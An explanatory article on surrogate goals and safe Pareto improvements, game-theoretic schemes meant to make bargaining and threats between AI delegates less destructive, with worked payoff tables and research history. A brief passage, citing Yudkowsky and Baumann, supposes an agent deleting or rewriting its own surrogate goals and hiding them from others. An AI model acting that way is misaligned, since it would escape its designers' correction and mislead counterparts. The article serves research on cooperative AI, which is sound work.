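# Cooperative dispositions in AI systems: surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

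## Threats between AI systems and the idea of a surrogate goal

An AI agent that negotiates for a person, a company or a state can face threats of damage if it refuses a demand. Sometimes the agent mistakes the threat for a bluff while the threatener wrongly expects the agent to give in, and the threatener carries out the threat. This harms the people the agent represents, and the threatener uses up resources and gains nothing. Over the past decade, a small group of researchers has looked for dispositions that designers could build into AI agents to make this outcome rarer or less harmful. The most developed is the *surrogate goal*, an added goal that has no value to the people the agent serves and is meant to draw threats away from what they do value. The *safe Pareto improvement* generalises this idea to include other ways of making bargaining less destructive for everyone involved.

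The person, company or state is the *principal*, and the agent that bargains for it is the *delegate*. A threat here is an announcement that one will harm the other side unless it complies, when the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing the harm. A threat influences a delegate only if the delegate has some reason to believe it. Threats therefore depend largely on *credible commitments*, which are binding promises about future action that the other party can check or has good reason to believe. AI systems may be able to make such promises in new ways, for instance by deploying a subagent that must follow instructions the other side can audit.

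The game of Chicken shows how bargaining can go wrong. It takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In a bargaining version, two delegates divide a contract worth $100. Each can insist on $60 or settle for $40. If both settle, they split the remaining $20 evenly. If both insist, the deal collapses and neither principal gets anything.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B insists on $60 | B settles for $40 |
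|---|---|---|
| A insists on $60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A settles for $40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

When one side insists and the other settles, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium. Chicken has one equilibrium that favours A and another that favours B, and the problem of choosing between them is called *equilibrium selection*. If each delegate expects the equilibrium that favours its side, both insist and both principals get zero. This is a *bargaining failure*, an outcome worse for all parties than some deal they could have had.

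The ability to commit can make this worse. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but can verify what the other has done only after a delay. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

A principal who expects to win the standoff will refuse to agree on $50 each beforehand. An even split is a *Pareto improvement* over a collapsed deal, meaning that it leaves no party worse off and at least one better off, but it is not one over a 60–40 split, because somebody loses $10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that disagreement about what would happen by default can therefore block any particular deal, even between players who can bind themselves jointly. Both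 sides could more easily accept a change that softens the collapse and leaves every other outcome as it was. A surrogate goal is an attempt at that kind of change for threats.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk and its proposals

The idea of surrogate goals came out of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity that tries to reduce *s-risks* (risks of astronomical suffering). These are futures in which a significant fraction of sentient beings remain in intense misery with no way out. CLR expects that such a future would most likely involve very powerful AI, and most of its research concerns conflict between AI systems. Threats are an obvious way for such conflict to cause suffering. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* argued in 2017 that if an AI system infers and serves human preferences, another system might try to extort it by threatening to violate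 those preferences as effectively as it can, for example by killing people.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), posted by Stefan Torges, reports that a funding shortfall had forced the Center (CLR) to cut its 2023 budget by 30 percent. CLR sought at least $750,000 to extend its reserves from six months to nine. Its conflict group, led by Jesse Clifton, had begun moving from the general causes of AI conflict to specific interventions, and it named four. Besides surrogate goals, the group wanted to prevent conflict-seeking preferences such as spite, which *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines as valuing the frustration of others' preferences for its own sake. It also wanted to prevent commitment races, in which parties hurry to bind themselves before the other side does, and was developing content for a manual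 to advise the overseers of AI training on cooperation. The group was also building what it described as the first Cooperative AI dataset for evaluating language models. In 2023 it planned to finish assessing the interventions, choose which to develop and extend its tests of language models. CLR had not yet shared most of the year's research with its intended audience, so outsiders could judge little of this work.

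A year later Clifton, by then executive director, reported that research on commitment races had merged with research on safe Pareto improvements, and that most of it remained private. CLR had asked how an implementation of surrogate goals could be credible and also make a difference, given that AI systems might adopt such goals unprompted; one idea was to monitor computing power. A project to implement surrogate goals in language models had started. Concern about conflict-seeking preferences had led to the work on spite. The reasoning was that developers might be able to shape an AI system's dispositions coarsely even if they failed to align it fully. The evaluators had tested GPT-4 and Claude on existing scenarios and had helped build Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the game Diplomacy for research on cooperation. Nobody had yet drafted the manual, though Clifton thought the team could now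 write basic recommendations, such as leaving the hardest bargaining questions to wiser successors.

Clifton stepped down in January 2025. In the announcement from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Clifton cited a growing conviction that nobody can tell whether interventions against s-risks increase or reduce expected suffering. CLR's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but its board and remaining staff had not. CLR has continued the work, and its current plans for safe Pareto improvements are in DiGiovanni's agenda.

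A body with close ties to CLR helped fund some of the later research. The Cooperative AI Foundation was announced in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Jonas Vollmer as a co-founder of both CLR and Macroscopic Ventures. Clifton is a trustee of CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, to which the Swiss funder promised another $3 million. Conitzer advises the foundation, and the laboratory's assistant director, Caspar Oesterheld, worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018. The foundation also gave £74,344 to Mia Taylor at CLR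 to study how training might select for cooperative dispositions (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). It now has partners well outside this circle, and in June 2026 it opened a funding call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British funding agency ARIA. Still, largely the same people have proposed and tested surrogate goals.

### How a surrogate goal works

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the mechanism with two business rivals, Alice and Bob. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI delegate. Alice wants Bob out of the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against his business unless he leaves. This is the *default threat*, which targets something Bob cares about.

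Suppose Bob has already given his delegate an extra goal, which is to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Suppose also that Alice can verify this. She can now make a *surrogate threat* instead: "Leave the market or I burn $100." This threat costs her the same to carry out as the original, and the delegate gives in to it just as often. But if the delegate refuses and Alice carries it out, she loses her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

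To illustrate the size of the gain, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200, the advertisements would cost him $500, and Alice carries out her threat after 40 percent of refusals. Refusing then costs Bob $200 on average (0.4 × $500), the same as giving in, so the delegate has no financial reason to prefer either. Suppose also that it gives in 70 percent of the time and that Alice earns $150 if Bob leaves.

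| | Advertisements | Burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected loss from giving in | 0.7 × 200 = $140 | $140 |
| Bob's expected loss from threats Alice carries out | 0.3 × 0.4 × 500 = $60 | $0 |
| Bob's total expected loss | $200 | $140 |
| Alice's expected gain | 0.7 × 150 − 0.12 × 100 = $93 | $93 |

Alice loses nothing by the switch, because her costs and her chances of success are unchanged. Bob saves $60 but still expects to lose $140 to extortion. Baumann acknowledges that the scheme removes the harm of carrying out threats but does not reduce concessions to them.

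The scheme protects Bob only if his delegate makes real concessions when Alice threatens to burn money, even though burning it can't hurt him. Bob would like the delegate to refuse every such threat, but Alice would then see that the surrogate threat gets her nowhere and go back to advertisements.

A policy of never giving in would save Bob more if Alice believed it and gave up. But she would lose her $93, so she has a reason to fight the policy, perhaps by running the advertisements anyway to punish him for adopting it. If Bob instead paid Alice to go away, he would have to guess what her position is worth. If he offers $60, she does better by threatening him; if he offers $140, he overpays; and if she never meant to threaten him, he pays for nothing. A surrogate goal doesn't require this estimate, because Alice is as likely to get her way with the new threat as she was with the old one.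 Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements because they don't rely on assumptions about how the parties would otherwise have behaved.

### Origins and conditions

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Baumann named it in a 2017 post. In Baumann's example, a woman who fears for her life acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist should then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life.

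In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) independently considered a similar device as a safeguard against an AI system that ends up maximising the opposite of what people value. Yudkowsky thought that it fails because the altered goals are unstable. Once the agent truly cares about the sphere, it has the same reason as before to protect itself, and it may add another surrogate or delete the one it has. Baumann replied that the agent could also come to value keeping its altered goals, but conceded that it is unclear how to implement this without blocking changes the agent might later have good reason to make. In Baumann's view, an agent that picks its whole policy in advance would avoid this problem. It would take threats against the surrogate seriously because that was the best policy, without needing to rewrite its goals.

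One of Baumann's conditions for a good surrogate goal is that it should not interfere with ordinary business. The sphere is deliberately odd. Nobody makes one by accident, so an aversion to it changes nothing until a threat arises. An aversion to burning money works less well, because a delegate might spend effort preventing it where no threat exists. A goal that applies only under threat would solve this, but the delegate would then need to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

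The surrogate should also be separate from the original goal. If someone who fears death adopts "prevent murder" as a surrogate, a single death threat targets both goals. Even if the goals are separate, Alice might threaten both to burn $100 and to buy advertisements, to make the threat as large as possible, and giving the surrogate more weight does not reliably stop her. Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit on how bad the threatened outcome can be. If the delegate objects more to a bigger sphere, or to more cash being burned, a threatener can raise the stakes without harming anything of value.

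Alice also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. If she thinks it is a ruse, she will threaten the advertisements, and Bob will be no better or worse off than before. A delegate that already has the surrogate goal has an incentive to hide it, because publicizing it invites threats. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it.

A surrogate goal differs from a tougher bargaining strategy in that it should be neutral towards the threatener, meaning that adopting it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If adopting it hurts threateners, they may retaliate against the original goal, and if it helps them, it encourages extortion. Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. If platinum became cheaper, for example, the sphere would become a better threat. Baumann would therefore prefer a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that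 of the original goal.

### Obstacles to deflecting threats

Neutrality also depends on facts that only one side may know. Baumann calls this the problem of private information in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose Alice has a secret discount, so the $100 advertising campaign costs her only $80. Threatening the campaign is worth 0.7 × 150 − 0.12 × 80 = $95.40 to her, against $93 for threatening to burn $100. She therefore still threatens the campaign, and Bob's surrogate goal doesn't protect him.

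Bob can make the surrogate threat more attractive to Alice. If his delegate minds the burning of $75 as much as the advertisements, the surrogate threat is worth $96 to Alice and she switches to it. But Bob can't see who gets a discount on advertisements, and a rival who pays full price for them now has a cheaper way to threaten him. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) calculates this effect using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for predicting how two parties split a gain. The target's concession grows by half of what the threatener saves, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for the credibility of the threat. With a saving of $25 and a factor of 0.4, Bob concedes $5 more.

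A surrogate goal trades that loss against the benefit of deflecting threats. The benefit equals the harm from an executed threat, times the probability of execution, times the chance that the threatener prefers to attack the surrogate. In Baumann's example, the threatener's private payoffs from executing each threat follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If the surrogate is no more attractive on average than the original goal, it deflects half of all threats. Making it more attractive by 2 units raises the share to 92 percent, but the threatener's expected gain from being able to target the surrogate rises from about 0.56 to 2.05, and the bargaining loss grows in proportion. No setting makes deflection nearly certain while keeping the loss negligible. A surrogate may still be worthwhile when the threatened harm is enormous, as in the cases that worry CLR.

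Oesterheld and colleagues describe another adjustment, which leaves the surrogate alone and makes the default threat less rewarding. This helps even without secret discounts, because a delegate that treats both threats identically gives Alice no reason to choose the harmless one. If Bob's delegate gives in to advertising threats 65 percent of the time instead of 70, the expected value of the default threat drops to $86.30 for the Alice with the discount, and she prefers threatening to burn money, which is worth $93. That is still $2.40 less than the $95.40 she could expect before Bob changed anything, so the variant gives up a little of the neutrality that made the scheme attractive. If she overlooks the surrogate goal through incompetence, she also meets more refusals than before and runs the advertisements in 14 percent of cases instead of 12.

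Alice may be unsure how much the delegate cares about the surrogate goal. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, models a threatener who knows fairly well how vulnerable the original goal is but has only a vague idea about the surrogate. If she mainly fears wasting a threat on a target that hardly cares, she will want a margin of safety. With a variance of 0.1 for the original goal and 1 for the surrogate (on a logarithmic scale), Baumann's formula implies that her median estimate of vulnerability must be about 57 percent higher for the surrogate before she will threaten it. This margin reduces Bob's bargaining power.

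Surrogate goals are harder to use with many parties. Suppose every member of a family fears for the same person's life, and each adopts an unrelated surrogate goal. A threat to that person's life still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to one surrogate puts pressure on only one member, so an extortionist may well prefer the original threat. Baumann proposes a shared scheme that assigns similar surrogates to similar goals, but there is no obvious way to coordinate on one, and individual members might gain by departing from it.

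The remaining obstacle is a conflict between two of Baumann's conditions. A surrogate goal should not affect the delegate's behaviour until someone makes a threat, but people usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does. An observer therefore sees plenty of evidence that Bob's delegate protects his business and none that it cares about money being burnt. The delegate could demonstrate the surrogate goal by spending resources on it, but at Bob's expense. Baumann would prefer that developers build AI systems whose goals outsiders can inspect directly, so that Alice could check the surrogate goal without waiting for the delegate to act on it.

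## Proofs that a game can be made safer for every player

Baumann's surrogate goal deals with one threatener and one target. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask more generally whether principals who have delegates play a game for them can change the delegates' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, however the delegates would otherwise have played. By default, each principal tells its delegate only "do the best you can for us", because the delegates understand the game better. The principals can't predict what the delegates will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals can't assign probabilities to the delegates' choices either, since there is no accepted theory of which equilibrium players should choose when there are several.

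The problem would be much easier if the principals could assign probabilities to the game's outcomes. They could calculate their expected payoffs and agree on an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, that gives both more on average. Without those probabilities, they need a change that helps in every case.

### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country leaves its response to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army.

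| Payoffs (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both commissions will therefore raise armies. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken in which the countries go to war if both make demands.

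The two parliaments can do better by jointly changing their instructions. They tell the commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were war, worth −3 to each side, even though the clash is really worth 1 to each.

| Default outcome (both armed) | New outcome (both unarmed) | Payoffs the commissions pursue in either case | True payoffs of the new outcome |
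|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same dilemma as before, so they should resolve it the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that they play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each side demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then has probability 1/16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions the commissions still clash with probability 1/16, but a clash now gives each country 4 more than war did, so each country's expected payoff rises to 0.75 + 4/16 = 1. The proof does not depend on these probabilities. If Bobbesia's commission were certain to back down, Aliceland would get 2 before and after the change, and if both commissions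 were certain to demand, each country would gain 4.

The false payoff is essential. If the parliaments banned armies but left the true payoffs in place, demanding would always beat refraining, and both countries would get 1 every time. If Aliceland had expected Bobbesia to back down, it would lose a point under the ban and might well refuse it. With the false payoff, the commissions still dread a clash, so each country keeps whatever bargaining advantage it had.

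### The definition and the two assumptions

Let G be the original game and G′ the game that the principals tell their delegates to play. G′ uses some or all of the actions in G, possibly with different payoffs. Write Π(G) for the outcome the delegates would reach in G, and u for the principals' true payoffs. Then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty, for every principal.

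Under a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), each principal does at least as well with the new instructions as it would have with the old ones, however the delegates play. The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better. An ordinary Pareto improvement on average payoffs is weaker, because it can leave a principal worse off in some cases and make up for it in others.

Proving such a claim requires some knowledge of how play in G relates to play in G′. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a statement of this relation an *outcome correspondence*. It links each outcome of G to one or more outcomes of G′ without assigning probabilities, as in "if the commissions would have gone to war in G, they will clash unarmed in G′". G′ is an SPI on G exactly when some outcome correspondence from G to G′ holds and never lowers any player's true payoff.

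The correspondence for the Demand Game depends on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never play a strictly dominated action, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. This links the full table to its top left corner. The second is that delegates play isomorphic games isomorphically. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs, by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant, turns one game into the other. This links the top left corner to the unarmed version. Together, these links give the table above, in which no payoff falls.

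The two assumptions are at least compatible, since some delegates would satisfy both. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine delegates who remove a game's dominated actions, look up the remaining pattern of payoffs in a book and play what the book recommends.

Real delegates may not satisfy these assumptions. The first can fail if the delegates can make commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The second can fail because of what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that stand out because of labels or context. A commission might make bolder demands when it risks a diplomatic embarrassment than when it risks a war, even if its instructions give the two the same score. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, so the two games would no longer be isomorphic. The theorem then still holds, but it covers fewer situations.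 Finding out whether a particular delegate ignores the labels requires testing that delegate.

### Commitments by both sides or by one

Each parliament's instruction must depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade and get 5. Both parliaments can instead give this instruction: "If the other country has given this same instruction, play the unarmed game; otherwise demand with an army." A country that deviates faces an armed demand, against which it can get at most 0, so neither has a reason to deviate as long as it expects at least 0 by default. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the general version by treating the instructions as a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's.

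Sometimes one player can bring about an SPI alone. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) reuses an example in which two owners each deploy a robot. The robots work best on the same project, but Owner 1 prefers project 1 and Owner 2 prefers project 2. The robots also share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both down. Owner 1 can commit Robot 1 not to steal, and Robot 2 then does better by allowing free access.

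| Projects chosen by Robots 1 and 2 | Owners' payoffs with theft and tight control | Owners' payoffs with no theft and free access | Payoff Robot 1 pursues after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |

Owner 1 must also make Robot 1 pursue its old payoffs, shown in the last column. If Robot 1 pursued its true payoffs, it would get 3 whether or not it stuck to project 1 when Robot 2 chose project 2. It would no longer lose anything by sticking to project 1, and Owner 2 might fear a tougher opponent. Owner 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so the contest over projects stays strategically the same. A surrogate goal also requires only one party, the target of a threat, to change its delegate.

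An owner with the power to commit could do better by being less considerate, if the other side went along with it. Owner 1 could bind Robot 1 to project 1 without theft, and would get 5 every time if Robot 2 simply made the best of it. But the other side may retaliate, as with Bob's policy of never giving in, whereas an SPI gives it no such grievance. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the risk of retaliation with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split.

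### How hard it is to find an improvement

Deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. A computer can check a proposed SPI quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every game. The designer has to find a smaller table inside the full one. It must have the same number of rows and columns as the game the delegates would really play, and each cell must be at least as good for everyone as the matching cell in that game. The number of possible matches can grow exponentially, but it stays manageable if elimination leaves only a few actions.

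The problem becomes easy if the principals can reassign outcomes freely. The delegates then choose between symbolic moves, and the principals decide in advance what each combination leads to. They might say, "Play as if you could go to war, but if you both demand, you will both refrain instead." A computer can go through the outcomes the delegates might reach and replace any that some mixture of real outcomes would improve on, in time polynomial in the size of the game. This assumes that the extra coordination does not change the payoffs. In the original story of Chicken it might change them, since the drivers win admiration for taking a real risk.

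Even with this freedom, the safety requirement rules out some changes that would raise both players' average payoffs. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the delegates might get 4 for one player and 0 for the other half the time, and the reverse the other half. Both players would average 2, while a different outcome would give each of them 3. No SPI can produce that outcome, because the player who would have received 4 would be worse off.

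### Choosing between games

The same reasoning can help someone who picks the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a principal who chooses which of several games a group will play. One example compares two versions of Chicken, where the second removes a dominated action from the first and changes each remaining payoff x to 2x + 4. Both players do better at every corresponding outcome in the second version, so a principal who cares about them should choose it and doesn't need to guess who will swerve. A principal with a different goal, such as its own profit, can look for a *safe improvement* by that standard. An auction designer could compare rules this way without assuming that the bidders will reach the best or the worst equilibrium.

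The 2025 paper also allows other assumptions about how games relate. One concerns pairs of games in which two players can coordinate on either of two outcomes, one better for both. If a change in payoffs only makes the action leading to the better outcome more attractive, players who would have chosen that action before should still choose it. With arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so again no efficient method is known. But under the paper's natural assumptions, a computer can find every safe improvement in a given list of games in polynomial time by repeatedly joining correspondences, as in the Demand Game. The older hardness result still holds because in that setting the designer must search a vast space of possible instructions.

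### Promises that others can check

Altered payoffs again raise the problem of proving that a surrogate goal is real. Bobbesia must believe that Aliceland's commission really fears a clash between unarmed leaders. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that rely only on promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game. Courts or reputation can enforce such promises, and the principals can play the game themselves.

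The simplest way to make a game safer for every player is a promise not to take certain actions. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in a contract, so Bob insists on a simple contract that suits neither of them. If she credibly promises not to use loopholes, he can accept a more flexible contract. In the paper's example, each player's payoff then rises by exactly 1 for every combination of demands, and the bargaining over terms is otherwise unchanged. Finding such a promise is NP-complete in general.

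A *token game* is more flexible. The players promise to carry out whatever real actions the game prescribes, then write symbolic moves on slips of paper and reveal them together. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can assert its claim with a navy or an announcement. By default, they get −10 each if both send navies and 2 each if both make announcements. If only one sends a navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The token game turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so these payoffs become −4 each, 3.2 each, and 5 and 2. The countries produce the new payoffs by drawing lots between real outcomes, including some that they would not have reached by default.

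This result is less reassuring than the one for the unarmed Demand Game. The players' goals haven't changed, so they will treat the token game like the original only if a clash remains proportionally as bad. If both countries choose token navies, they actually fight with probability 1/2. The payoffs are also averages, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) acknowledge in a longer version of the paper. The country that gets 5 on average receives 8 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise, so it can end up worse off than by default. The guarantee therefore covers uncertainty about how the countries play, but not about the random outcome.

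Token games also fail in many ordinary conflicts. A token game must change each of a player's payoffs v to mv + b, using the same positive m and the same b for all of that player's payoffs. If two different payoffs cannot change, none of that player's payoffs can. In the $100 contract game, nobody can improve on 60–40 or 40–60 without hurting someone, so each player's payoffs of 60 and 40 must stay fixed, and no token game can improve the payoffs from a collapse.

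If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise to replace bad outcomes and leave the rest alone. An SPI then exists whenever some outcome they might reach could be improved, but few players can prove what they would have done.

### Burning, paying and betting

In a later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three kinds of commitment to token games. Their main example is "Chicken with Concede".

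| Payoffs (Player 1, Player 2) | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so Player 2 would not concede. Yet conceding produces the largest combined payoff, 8. If the players can also promise side payments, they can use that surplus to turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5.

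| Token outcome | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players really do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

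A player who was sure of winning still gets 5, and every other payoff rises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players can transfer any amount without loss.

A player's promise to destroy, or "burn", some of its own payoff can also help. In one game, an outcome worth 4 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2 must become worth 5 and 0 to preserve the strategic structure, but the players can't raise Player 1's payoff without also raising Player 2's. They can reach 5 and 5, however, and Player 2 can then burn its 5. In two-player games where ordinary token games fail, burning can benefit only one of the players.

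The third kind of commitment involves an outside bettor, and it works even for the $100 contract. The principals promise that if both delegates insist on $60 in the token game, they will take the contract anyway and give the whole $100 to whoever holds a certain security. They sell the security beforehand and split the proceeds. If the delegates play the mixed equilibrium, in which each insists with probability 1/5, the security pays out 4 percent of the time and is worth $4. Selling it at that price gives each principal an extra $2 whatever happens in the game. Their combined expected payoff rises from $96 to $100, which is the most the contract can yield.

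Such a scheme exists for almost any game in which the combined payoff varies. The bettor must be willing to estimate the chance of a clash. The bettor must also have no influence over play, because they profit when the delegates fail to agree. The principals must keep the price secret until the game is over, or it could change their beliefs about each other.

### A test on random games

To see how often the methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, drawing each payoff independently from the range 0 to 1. They did not include outside bettors. The gains below are increases in the players' combined payoff, assuming that every outcome left after elimination is equally likely. Games with no SPI count as zero in the averages.

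| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agreeing on one outcome, with side payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Altering the delegates' goals | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Altering the delegates' goals, with side payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with side payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

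Token games with side payments stand out, but 71 percent of their SPIs benefit only one player. They benefit both players in about 13 percent of games, barely more often than altered goals with side payments. When they work, the gain averages about 0.33, compared with 0.65 for altered goals without payments.

The rates also depend on which actions the players can rule out. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also eliminated actions that do worse than some random mixture of others, the rates rose by 11 to 54 percent, depending on the method. The overall results were similar when they drew payoffs from a normal distribution.

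Testing every method on the same random games makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how often an SPI would be available in a real conflict. In 7.5 percent of the games, one agreed outcome is at least as good for both players as anything they might otherwise reach, so they don't need to settle who would have won. Most of the games in which ordinary token games help are these easy cases.

Real conflicts also have structure that games with independently drawn payoffs lack. War is usually bad for both sides, and a threatener can often find a harmless action that costs as much as the harmful one, such as burning money instead of buying advertisements. A random payoff table is unlikely to contain such a pair of actions, so the 6.4 percent for altered goals may understate how often surrogate goals could work. But two hostile states may have no way to make the large, reliable payments that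 the 46.3 percent depends on.

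## Arguments over whether agents would adopt these schemes

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off as before if all of them adopt it, but each party decides for itself whether to do so. A company may fear that rivals will bargain harder against a delegate that accepts a less damaging form of conflict, and two companies that both want an SPI may insist on different ones.

### The fear of losing bargaining power

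In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when players would individually choose an SPI. The players are in a program game and may have wrong beliefs about each other's programs. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's principals, they assign probabilities to what the other side will do and choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff.

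In the paper's Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals, who meet only if both assistants pick the same time slot.

| What the assistants pick | Payoff to Player 1 | Payoff to Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player thinks the other will probably give way to a program that always names its player's favourite slot. Both then submit such a program, one naming slot 1 and the other slot 2, so the players don't meet.

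A *renegotiation program* is a wrapper around the program a player would otherwise have submitted, its default program. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program as usual.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Each player has supplied a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones at least as good for both players. The program applies both rules to the default outcome.
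4. If the two rules give the same result, the program plays its part in that result. Otherwise it takes its default action.

If both rules replace every clash with slot 3, the principals meet there and each gets 1 instead of 0. The opening demands stay the same, and the replacement outcome can still be bad. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one AI system demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and fail to agree, but then both try to seize control without using the device.

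The wrapper never leaves Player 1 worse off, whatever probabilities Player 1 assigns to the programs Player 2 might submit. If Player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, or its rule gives a different result, both sides fall back on their defaults and Player 1 gets what it would have got without the wrapper. If the results match, Player 1 does at least that well.

This argument assumes that nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate. Suppose Player 2's program accepts slot 1 if Player 1's program always names it, but insists on slot 2 against any renegotiation program. Player 1 then gets 3 by always naming slot 1, but 0 with the renegotiation wrapper. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs like Player 2's implausible, because a renegotiation program treats an opponent who won't renegotiate exactly as its default program would, so Player 2 has no obvious reason to treat the two differently.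 They also assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

### Disagreement over which improvement to use

The wrapper helps only if the two players' rules match. If Player 1 will replace a clash only with slot 1 and Player 2 only with slot 2, they still clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem*. They suggested that a player could accept whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. This avoids a clash but lets the other side choose the SPI.

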